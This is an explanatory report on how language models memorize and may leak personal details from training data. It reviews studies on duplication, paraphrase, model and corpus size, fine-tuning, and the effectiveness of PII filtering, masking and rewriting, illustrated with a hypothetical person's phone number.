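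Varied repetition can also come from one person's use of a chatbot. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an article for Imperial College London, Ntumba (2026) gives the example of someone who updates tax documents with an AI assistant every month. If the developer trains on those conversations, each one could pass a deduplication filter even though the same income and address appear in all of them. In the underlying study, a full paraphrase contributed no more than about a third as much to memorization as an exact copy, so Ntumba's claim that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies is too strong for full paraphrases.

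Even that third may be a poor guide to personal details, because Shilov and colleagues measured memory for the wording of a passage and found that meaning had little influence. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a value of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random replacements, and paraphrases added more to memory of the passage when they kept more of the original words. A stranger looking for Hanne's number needs only the digits, which any accurate paraphrase of the parish minutes would leave unchanged.

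*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens to the facts themselves. Hubble is a family of open models whose developers planted known texts in the training data, including biographies of invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birthplace, a birth date, a university and an email address, and the developers repeated some biographies up to 256 times. For most of the models, every repetition was an exact copy. For two, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the developers had a language model reword each copy and used a program to reject any version that left out a detail.

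Deduplication based on long exact matches would not reliably catch such rewordings, yet the models still learned the facts. In the easiest test, the prompt supplied the rest of a person's biography and the model chose the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 100% accuracy when trained on exact copies and 89% when trained on reworded copies. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which used the original wording that only the model trained on exact copies had seen.

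The result reversed when the prompt gave only the person's name. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies answered more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that varied wording helps a model remember the meaning better, while exact repetition leads it to memorize the text. A plausible reason is that a model that always sees a birth date after the same sentence can learn to rely on that sentence, whereas if the sentence keeps changing, the name is one of the few clues that stay the same.

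This finding doesn't necessarily contradict the result that memorization depends on wording, because the two experiments measured different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognized a particular 100-token passage, whereas the Hubble biographies tested whether it could supply a fact that every version contained. Another Hubble experiment supports this reading. The developers planted reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, together with their answers, and the models did no better than chance on the original questions. Models evidently don't learn every kind of content from paraphrases, and names paired with fixed details may be especially easy.

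The advantage of varied wording also depended on the model and the test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies couldn't write out the details when asked, though it could sometimes pick them from a list. Each rewording repeated a person's whole biography, while Hanne's fifty documents might share only her name and number. Few private people appear in a corpus hundreds of times. Nobody has yet tested a case like hers, with one detail scattered across unrelated documents, and compared the results with and without deduplication.

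Still, the Hubble result is a reason to worry about association recall, which requires only a person's name. Deduplication works best on copied pages, which mainly help a model continue a text that someone else already has. It leaves varied mentions in place, and in a large enough model these may do more than copies to link a phone number to a name. Varied mentions also weaken differential privacy when the guarantee covers one training record at a time. Each record may have only a small effect on the model, but many can add up to a large one, as Kandpal and colleagues point out for duplicates and near-duplicates. If Hanne's number appears in fifty different documents, a developer has to search for the number itself to reduce how often it occurs in the training data.

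## Do more data and bigger models raise or lower the risk?

A developer who can't find every mention of Hanne Dekker's phone number can still make those mentions a smaller share of the training data by adding other text. Developers already keep adding text to make models more capable, and they also build larger models. If the number of mentions stays the same, a larger corpus weakens memorization of the phone number, but a larger model strengthens it.

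### The same biographies in two corpora

The best evidence on both effects comes from Hubble, the models whose developers planted biographies of invented people in the training data. Wei and colleagues trained eight main models, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), training length (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and text (with or without the planted passages). They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that overlapped with the passages to keep these counts accurate.

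On the real web, details with many copies differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being more likely to belong to companies or famous people. Assigning the number of copies at random removes such differences, so if a model remembers biographies with 16 copies better than those with four, the extra copies are the reason. The biographies with no copies show how much a model can guess. Even the models trained without planted text could sometimes give a person's nationality from the name.

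With the same number of copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly every test when it was trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A likely reason is that the copies are further apart in the longer run, which gives the model more time to forget between them. If a text has sixteen copies, one comes up about every 3,000 parameter updates in the shorter run and every 15,000 in the longer one.

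Hubble kept the number of copies fixed, but in a real web crawl that number may grow with the corpus. If a developer collects five times as many pages and finds five times as many copies of Hanne's page, her share of the corpus stays the same, so the larger corpus does not protect her.

The table compares the two model sizes using a membership test, which judges from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. It shows how often the test ranked a planted biography above one the model had never seen, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would score 50%.

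| Copies of the biography | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

The larger model reached a similar score with roughly a quarter as many copies. Model shape mattered much less than size, as 1-billion-parameter models with more layers memorized only slightly more than those with fewer.

The scores for a single copy are close to what guessing would produce, which supports Mireshghallah and Li's view that text appearing fewer than four times in pretraining poses little risk. But the result is averaged over many biographies and comes from one simple test.

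Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, also varied the number of copies. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within the same training run. In one, they added a rare token to the end of thousands of conversations and included each conversation 1, 4 or 16 times. The measured risk was twice as high with 16 copies as with one. With other kinds of token, they found significant leakage only at 16 copies.

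A doubling is much smaller than the effect Kandpal and colleagues found, where models reproduced text with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as text with one. But the experiments measured different things. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether an observer could tell that a conversation was in the training data, which an unusual token makes possible after a single inclusion. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often models reproduced text unprompted, which hardly ever happened when the training data held only one copy.

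### How much the questioner already knows

Learning that a biography was in the training data also reveals much less than extracting details from it. When the prompt contained most of a person's biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy after training on only 16 copies of it. Some of these tests let the model choose from ten candidates, so guessing would have scored 10%. Tests that required it to write out the detail were harder.

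Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name, although rewording the copies narrowed that gap in the larger model. Each biography ended with a long random identifier, the closest equivalent to Hanne's phone number. The models could write it out after seeing the rest of the biography, but when given only the name, they continued with a generic statement instead. Email addresses were easier to recover. For the most repeated biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time.

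Someone who already has most of the club's page could therefore get Hanne's number from a model more easily than a stranger could. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Sander and colleagues showing that the amount of verbatim memorization doesn't necessarily predict what people can extract with ordinary questions. A developer who sees less word-for-word copying after training on a larger corpus can't assume that association recall has fallen as much.

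### Risk per person and the number of people exposed

Dilution seems to conflict with data minimization. With a larger corpus, a model memorizes each rare detail less strongly, but the corpus also includes more people. Suppose a corpus contains details about 1 million people, and a model trained on it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing any given person's details. The developer then makes the corpus five times larger, so it covers 5 million people. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

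| Corpus | People covered | Risk per person | Expected number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Larger, weak dilution | 5 million | 1 in 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Larger, strong dilution | 5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 500 |

The original million people are safer in both cases, but the total number exposed falls only if the risk per person falls more than fivefold. The 4 million new people had no risk of this kind before, so if Hanne is one of them, she is worse off even with strong dilution. Hubble can't show which case is more realistic, because Wei and colleagues planted the same biographies in both corpora.

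In practice, a developer can get much of both benefits. If people-search sites make up 1% of a corpus, removing them increases each remaining document's share of the corpus by only about 1%. The developer can also replace them with text that contains few personal details, such as program code. Wei and colleagues diluted the biographies with ordinary web pages and didn't test whether other kinds of text work as well.

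### Early text fades

The order of the text matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, placing all the planted passages in one half or one quarter of the run. When the passages came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, but when they came only in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on the same passages spread over the whole run.

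Checkpoints saved during training show this forgetting. The models' memory of passages that appeared 256 times grew until they had seen every copy, then decayed. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar bias towards recent text. The statistical markers they added late in training were easier to detect in the finished model than those added earlier.

Mireshghallah and Li cite research suggesting that models memorize less as they become more fluent, because they rely more on general patterns. This and the timing results could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A fluent model might memorize less of each new passage but still retain passages from late in training best, because it has had less time to forget them.

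Placing sensitive text early in training does not fully protect it. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted exam questions with their answers early in training, then trained the model for several times as long without them. The finished model still had a measurable advantage on the questions that had been repeated 144 times. Later text can also revive details that a model seemed to have forgotten. A developer also has to find sensitive text before moving it to the start, and once it is found, removing it may be simpler. Moving it makes most sense when the text is worth keeping despite the personal details in it.

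### Models have room for every phone number

A model might have too little room to store the details of obscure people. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on strings of random tokens. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them.

Morris and colleagues measured storage in bits. A random ten-digit phone number is one of 10¹⁰ equally likely possibilities, so it contains log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. If a trained model gives the right number a probability *p*, someone using the model needs only −log₂ *p* more bits to specify it. With *p* = 1/8, that is three bits, so the model has stored the other 30. The researchers added up the stored bits over all the strings in a training set. As they enlarged the set, the total grew and then levelled off at about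 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, enough for more than 800 million ten-digit numbers. The roughly 300,000 North American phone numbers in the Pile would take up less than 0.05% of that space. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts the facts in one invented biography, not counting the name, at about 47.6 bits, not much more than a phone number.

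The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain for a model this large, because it comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. Other experiments have produced lower estimates. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found about 2 bits per parameter for facts in invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for another family of small models. Even at 0.78 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold nearly 190 million phone numbers, so limited capacity doesn't protect Hanne.

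### Competition between texts

A model has room to store any one detail from its training data, but not all of them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by their estimate of capacity could store about 0.002 bits per token. Training divides this capacity among all the texts and favours whatever most reduces the model's average prediction error.

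This competition can be strong. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much other text and let the model see each biography 100 times, its capacity for the biographies fell 20-fold. With 1,000 exposures, it fell only 1.3-fold. Adding a special token at the start of each biography, much like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold because the model learned which text was rich in facts. Labeling web pages by source could similarly help a model retain more from a site full of personal details, despite the other text in its training data.

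Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that competition can produce a sharp threshold. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of web text and biographies of 1.28 million invented people. When biographies made up 30% of the mix, the model recalled almost none of the facts from a prompt with the person's name. At 40%, it recalled about 80%. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mix with 20% biographies, drawn from a smaller set, still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

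Their explanation treats capacity as a budget. Let *M* be the model's capacity, and suppose its error on ordinary web text is *C* + *A*/*M*^α, a formula that fits real models fairly well. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then reduces the error by α*A*/*M*^(α+1). Spending that unit on a fact reduces the error in proportion to *f*, the frequency of the fact in the corpus. The fact is worth storing only when *f* is above a threshold that shrinks as the model grows:

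*f* > constant / *M*^(α+1)

In the experiments, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. A model ten times larger therefore has a threshold about 14 times lower. The same trend appeared in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, where larger models reliably answered questions about less popular subjects.

Hubble's results are compatible with this. The 70-million-parameter model failed on biographies that appeared about once every 170 million tokens, while Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model learned biographies that appeared once every 6 billion. Hubble's test was easier because its prompts contained most of the biography, but a model more than a hundred times larger should also have a much lower threshold. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt changes in real corpora because these are more varied than invented biographies, but they think each fact still has a threshold.

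Staab and colleagues warned that leaving some people out can raise the risk for those who remain. The rise can be abrupt if a model memorizes records only once they appear often enough. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter model memorized almost none of the 1.28 million biographies in its training data. They then randomly discarded half of the biographies but kept biographies' share of the corpus the same, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. A developer can avoid this by filling the gap with unrelated text instead of repeating the remaining records.

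### When the model and the corpus grow together

Developers often enlarge the model and the corpus together. Suppose both grow tenfold but the corpus gains no new mentions of Hanne. Her number becomes ten times rarer in the corpus, but the frequency needed to learn it falls about 14-fold, so the model becomes slightly more likely to learn it. This calculation extrapolates from small models and invented people, so the safest conclusion is that the two effects roughly cancel.

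Morris and colleagues reached a similar result with real web text. They predicted the success of a membership test from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training set, then checked the prediction on two larger models, one with 124 million parameters and one with about 1.56 billion. The test scored about 53 on the smaller model, trained on 14 million passages, and 55 on the larger one, trained on 171 million, where guessing would score 50. When each model was trained on about a ninth as much text, the scores were 98 and 96. The scores changed little when the model and the training set grew together, but fell almost to chance when only the training set grew.

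Their formula predicts that this kind of test will fail on any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say includes all contemporary language models. They also tried to extract training text by prompting the models with parts of it. When the training set was large and had no duplicates, the models completed training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen, so all the correct completions were good guesses.

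These results are for average passages, however, and may not apply to a phone number. A model can predict most of a typical web page from general knowledge of language, so storing the page would barely improve its predictions. The digits of a phone number are unpredictable, and Hanne's number may appear on many pages.

### Fine-tuning on small private datasets

Fine-tuning removes most of the protection that pretraining offers, because developers often train on a small dataset several times. It also comes at the end of training, when models are most likely to memorize text.

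Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned models on student essays containing real personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers. On all three, the models memorized more of each sensitive detail when the training set was smaller. This held across a more than tenfold range of sizes, whether training stopped at the best point or continued too long. *TRAP* therefore advises developers to pool as much data as possible.

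The best time to stop training was when the error on held-out examples was lowest. After that, memorization kept rising until the model had trained for roughly ten times as long. Stopping at the lowest-error point, known as early stopping, removed much of the memorization but protected rare, unpredictable details least. In one experiment, 20 of the 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorized these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone.

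Adding other data thus led the model to train on the secrets more times instead of diluting them. When the model trained on the 20 examples alone, it had nothing general to learn, so early stopping ended training after one pass. With the other 1,980 examples included, the model kept improving for several more passes and trained on the secrets again in each one. Extra text dilutes sensitive text only if it doesn't also lead the developer to repeat the sensitive text more often.

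Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped early. On the student essays, the largest model memorized the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. It memorized the least when the researchers lowered its rate. Larger models memorized more when training continued too long. Hubble's finding about size therefore doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning, where the learning rate and the stopping point can matter more.

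Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require a developer to find the sensitive text. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the main model on the other, penalizing it whenever it gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. The penalty falls mostly on details that appear in only one half, such as those about one person, rather than on patterns common to both. On the 20 favourite numbers, this brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model and barely reduced accuracy in predicting held-out text. The defence offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

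### Names that the model never had to write

In many fine-tuning tasks, personal details in the input are irrelevant to the answer. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues studied this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), using 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of each summary. People's names appeared only in the input, yet fine-tuning made a 1-billion-parameter model more confident in predicting them.

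To test for leaks, the researchers gave each model the 50 tokens before a name. In a stronger test, they also gave it the name's first letter. The table shows how many different names each model completed correctly in the stronger test.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 12 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 25 |
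| Gemma 3 4B | 24 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44 | 36 |

The larger models' higher counts before fine-tuning are better explained by an ability to guess names than by memorization. Szep and colleagues take them as a sign that size amplifies memorization, but the summaries were private, so the original models had almost certainly never seen them. A first letter and some context can be enough to guess a common German name. After fine-tuning, the number of names rose or stayed the same in the four smallest models and fell in the three largest. These counts are small, but like the early-stopping results, they don't support a simple rule that larger models leak more after fine-tuning.

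Repetition also predicted less than it did in Hubble. The number of times a name appeared in the summaries explained under 24% of the variation in how often the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and how useful a name is for the task matter more than repetition.

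They also found much less leakage from a smaller set of 2,553 pathology reports. Those reports involved a different task and contained fewer names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size and is weak evidence against the finding that smaller datasets are riskier. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' result is the better guide because they varied the number of examples within the same task.

A hospital that leaves half its patients out of the training data could therefore increase the risk for the rest. Masking names avoids this, and a follow-up plan rarely depends on the patient's name.

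## How much do filtering and masking take out?

Masking protects people only if software can find their details, and developers usually run that software on text they have already cut down in other ways. OpenAI (2025) describes four steps in preparing its training text, as of August 2025:

1. OpenAI leaves out whole sources, such as spam sites, restricted-access sites and sites that mainly collect personal data.
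2. It removes duplicate content, including repeated personal data.
3. It runs a tool called Privacy Filter, which detects personal details in the remaining text and masks them.
4. It adds synthetic data, which is text that its own models generate.

Suppose Hanne Dekker's phone number is on a people-search site and on her beekeeping club's page. The first step removes the people-search site, regardless of how it formats phone numbers. The club's page stays, but the second step deletes copies of it, and the third should mask her name and number, leaving "To join, ring [PRIVATE_PERSON] on [PRIVATE_PHONE]". Adding synthetic data then makes real pages a smaller share of the corpus, but synthetic data can still contain personal details, because the model that generates it may have memorized some.

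OpenAI gives no figures for any of these steps. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, has more detail about sources but less about privacy. OpenAI reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as one source. The summary's only statement about filtering personal details is a reference to "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", which appears once for public datasets and once for users' conversations.

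OpenAI doesn't name the detector or say what kinds of detail it looks for, what share of the text it masks or how much it misses. The company entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing. It lists piracy sites and sites that opted out as excluded sources, but doesn't mention people-search sites. It also reports that it removed duplicates from public datasets and trained on synthetic data. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI still excluded people-search sites or used Privacy Filter for GPT-6 Astra, or how well any of the steps worked.

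### Filters that outsiders can inspect

Developers of open corpora publish their filters, most of which look for very few kinds of personal detail. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that its developers anonymized email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026) warns that names and phone numbers may remain in the data, though people can request removal through a form.

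*Apertus* (2025) describes a similar filter for an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The filter replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers but leaves phone numbers unchanged. The developers left mathematics and code unmasked because the filter raised too many false alarms there.

Apertus's developers also excluded sources based on robots.txt files, which site owners use to tell crawlers what they may collect. In January 2025, they checked these files for up to two million of the domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The decision to block crawlers belongs to site owners, who may not be the people their pages describe, so the page about Hanne stays in if her club has no robots.txt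 file.

Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus, masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *Dolma* (2024) reports that its developers replaced these details in documents with one to five matches, which made up 0.02% of documents, and deleted documents with more than five, which made up 0.001%. Reddit posts are short, so they deleted any post with a match.

These figures may not apply to newer models from the same project. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's general web pages came from a different corpus, DCLM-Baseline. For the next version, the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Their filters removed pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or not in English, among others. These filters cut 85% of the documents, roughly 4,000 times the share that Dolma's privacy rules affected. A club page might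 disappear just because it is short, but the filters don't target personal details, so they don't reliably protect any particular person.

### Pattern rules and classifiers

The open projects above use pattern rules, which search for strings with a fixed format, such as three digits, then three more, then four. These rules are fast, but they can't recognize a name or an illness. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which published a widely used set of them, notes that the set finds only a small proportion of the personal information in a corpus. Adding more patterns helps somewhat. *KLUE* (2021) reports masking 16 types of detail this way in a Korean corpus.

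Pattern rules also flag many harmless strings. Subramani and colleagues checked the 2023 rules, which they say Dolma's developers used, and found that almost none of the strings flagged as phone numbers were real. They wrote better rules that check for valid area codes and skip numbers near words such as "ISBN". Even so, only an estimated 22% of the 1.28 million strings that these rules flagged in the Pile were real phone numbers. One false alarm was 2147483647, a number common in computer code that begins with 214, the area code for Dallas.

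Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many real phone numbers their rules missed, because finding them would have required reading whole documents. The rules would miss Hanne's number, 555 0142, because they match only ten-digit numbers.

A classifier is a model trained to label text, and it can use the surrounding words as well as the format. OpenAI has released a version of its classifier, Privacy Filter, that anyone can download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model reads the text on both sides of each token and estimates how likely the token is to begin, continue or end a personal detail. A second step then chooses the most plausible consistent sequence of labels, so that the filter doesn't mask scattered fragments of a phone number. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text.

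The filter has eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most apply only to private individuals, so the filter should leave a company's switchboard number alone.

Subramani and colleagues considered classifiers too slow for a pretraining corpus, as did Dolma's developers. That objection looks weaker for Privacy Filter, which uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters on each token. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. At those rates, running the filter over a corpus would add about 0.2% to the computation needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on it.

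### How accurate is Privacy Filter?

Recall is the share of real personal details that a filter finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

On PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of invented text, OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall. Some apparent false alarms were personal details that the benchmark's makers had not labeled. After correcting for these, OpenAI reports 96.79% precision, 98.08% recall and an F1 score of 97.43%.

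Privacy Filter did much worse on SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions. Its F1 score was 54%, with 41% precision and 80% recall. Precision was low partly because SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, while the filter also masks details about others. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute the low recall to unusual types of account number. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised F1 to 96%.

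A hospital or law firm could label some of its own documents and fine-tune the filter in the same way. This is harder for a web corpus, which covers many kinds of documents. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally but has not published that version's accuracy on web text. It warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive medical, legal and financial work.

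### From 200 copies to four

Suppose a filter catches each copy of a phone number with probability *r*, independently of the other copies. If there are *n* copies, an average of *n*(1 − *r*) will remain, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − *r*ⁿ. The table uses Privacy Filter's corrected benchmark recall of 98.08% for *r*. This is an approximation because OpenAI measured recall on tokens, not whole phone numbers.

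| Copies before masking | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 200 | 3.84 | 98% |

A number that appears 200 times almost certainly stays in the corpus, but with only about four copies left. In the Hubble experiments, models memorized biographies that appeared four times much less than those that appeared dozens of times. Someone whose number appears three times has a 94% chance of disappearing from the corpus entirely. But if a million people had three copies each, more than 56,000 would still have at least one left.

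### The same mistake on every page

In practice, a filter's misses are correlated. If 200 websites copy the same page from Hanne's club, a filter that misses the number on one of them will probably miss it on all the others. In the extreme case, the filter has a 98% chance of removing the number from every copy and a 2% chance of leaving it on all 200. The average number of copies left unfiltered is still about four, but about 19 in a thousand people in this situation would get no protection. Deduplication reduces this problem when it catches the copies.

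The filter can also miss the same person repeatedly across different pages. De Bourcy and colleagues list uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials among its known weaknesses. If the filter doesn't recognize "Dekker" as a surname, it may miss Hanne's name wherever it appears.

The wording around a detail also affects whether the filter catches it. The table shows the filter's recall on short invented examples in which a cue, such as "my home landline number", came before the detail, came after it or was missing.

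| Type of detail | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

Suppose Hanne's number appears in three membership lists that don't label it as a phone number. At 32% recall, the chance that at least one copy survives is 97%, compared with 6% in the earlier calculation. Numbers in real lists would probably be easier to detect, because the examples without a cue contained only the detail itself, while a list usually has a heading or names beside the numbers.

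Unusual formatting also lowered recall, to 63% for details with odd spacing and 67% for numbers spelled out in words. Someone who writes a phone number in words to hide it from scrapers may therefore make it more likely to stay in the training data. Recall varied by language as well, from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa in one set of tests.

Even a filter that works as intended will leave some personal details in the data. Hanne's number is the club's public contact number, but it may also be her personal phone number. If the filter is designed to keep public contact numbers, it will leave hers on every page that lists it as one. A benchmark labeled under the same policy would not count this as an error.

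Recall on web text is probably well below 98%, because the benchmark consists of invented text in six European languages and OpenAI left out the types of detail that don't fit the filter's categories. If the filter failed to remove a sentence about someone's divorce, for example, that would not count as a miss, because no category covers it.

Detectors find a smaller share of personal details in real documents. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites tests on court cases by Pilán and colleagues, in which detectors found 84% to 93% of personal details after training on labeled examples and 77% without that training. A detector that found 80% of personal details would reduce 200 copies of a detail to 40. Someone whose detail appeared three times would have a 49% chance that at least one copy survived.

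### What a filtered web dataset still contained

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool after filtering. The dataset has 12.8 billion images with captions, collected from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. To protect privacy, its makers used software to find faces, which the download program blurs by default. People could also ask for their information to be removed.

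To check the face filter, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and inspected by hand those on which the two detectors disagreed. They found 854 images of real people in which the original software had detected no face. That is less than 1% of the sample, but it implies at least 100 million such images in the whole dataset. Most of the missed faces were small, which might make the people hard to identify. The images were also darker on average than those in which the software had detected faces, another sign that the filter misses some kinds of images more often than others.

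The filter also left in personal details other than faces. In a random 0.1% of the dataset, Hong and colleagues found credit cards, passports, driver's licences and birth certificates. They estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 136,000 résumés of people whose existence they could confirm online. Most of the résumés they checked included contact information, and some included disabilities or children's birth dates.

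This audit can't show how well text masking works, because CommonPool's makers tried to hide only faces. But it does show that a text filter can miss personal details in images. A program such as Privacy Filter can't read a résumé saved as an image unless another program extracts the text first. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than a billion images, including some that contain text, and its summary doesn't explain how it handles personal details in them.

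### Does masking reduce leakage?

In the clearest test of masking, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. For some models, they first masked 21 types of detail, including names, places and organizations. They then generated about four million tokens from each model and searched the output for details from the training data.

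The large GPT-2 model trained on court cases reproduced 23% of the personal details without masking and 0% with it. In another test, the researchers blanked out a name in a sentence from the training data and asked the model to choose the right one from 100 candidates. Masking reduced accuracy from 70% to 1%, the same as guessing.

These results probably make masking look better than it is, because the same detection software did both the masking and the measuring. If the software missed a surname in the training text, the name stayed there, and the software could miss it again in the model's output. The test still has some value, since software that misses a name in one sentence may recognize it in another. Lukas and colleagues conclude that masking can't fully prevent leakage.

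They also found that, without masking, a detail with twice as many copies leaked about twice as often. If this holds more generally, reducing 200 copies to four would cut leakage about 50-fold. Kandpal and colleagues' results for models trained from scratch suggest a much larger drop, because those models' output grew far faster than the number of copies.

A newer experiment, *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested details that a filter doesn't look for. Researchers fine-tuned two current open models on 5,000 invented patient records. The training data also included records for 100 more invented patients, each taking a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib", with some records repeated up to 64 times. The researchers then measured the probability the models assigned to the drug name when given the rest of the record, or when asked what the patient took.

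Masking the records with Privacy Filter made little difference to how much the drug names leaked. The filter worked as designed, since none of its eight categories covers medication. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well masking protects phone numbers.

The result may also overstate the harm that remains, because the researchers measured only the probability of the drug name, not whether someone could link it to a patient. Where the filter removed a patient's name, the model could still learn the drug but had less chance to learn who took it. However, an unusual treatment can identify a person when combined with other facts, and masking names leaves those facts in place.

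### Rewriting instead of masking

The same experiment also tested a method that doesn't depend on fixed categories. Before fine-tuning, a language model rewrote each record, substituting plausible but false details for any that were rare enough to identify the patient. In one example, it changed the name, birth date and address, and replaced "Mabsartinib" with a real cancer drug. It kept common information, such as high blood pressure and the usual medicine for it.

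This privacy-aware rewriting reduced leakage much more than masking. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the records, the models assigned the drug names low probability even when the original records had 64 copies. One likely reason is that GPT-5.5 rewrote each copy separately, so the made-up drug no longer appeared repeatedly. The instructions mattered, since ordinary paraphrasing that preserved every medical fact gave less protection. Stronger rewriting models generally protected privacy better.

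Replacing details with realistic inventions can also help when the software misses something. Suppose Hanne's phone number appears on three pages and the software misses one. If it replaces the other two with placeholders, the real number is the only one left beside her name. If it replaces them with two different invented numbers, the model isn't obviously more likely to produce the real one than either of the others. But the model may learn false facts about Hanne, and an invented number may belong to someone else.

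Rewriting offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and it takes a lot of computation because a language model has to generate every record again. That may be acceptable for 5,000 patient records, but trillions of tokens of web text would be a much bigger job. A developer can compare rewriting methods before training. When the researchers asked another model to score the privacy of the rewritten records, its scores closely tracked the leakage they later measured.

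### No matched test of masking in pretraining

No one appears to have published a comparison of what two models reveal about people when both were trained from scratch on a large web corpus and differ only in whether the data was masked. The experiments described above tested masking only in fine-tuning.

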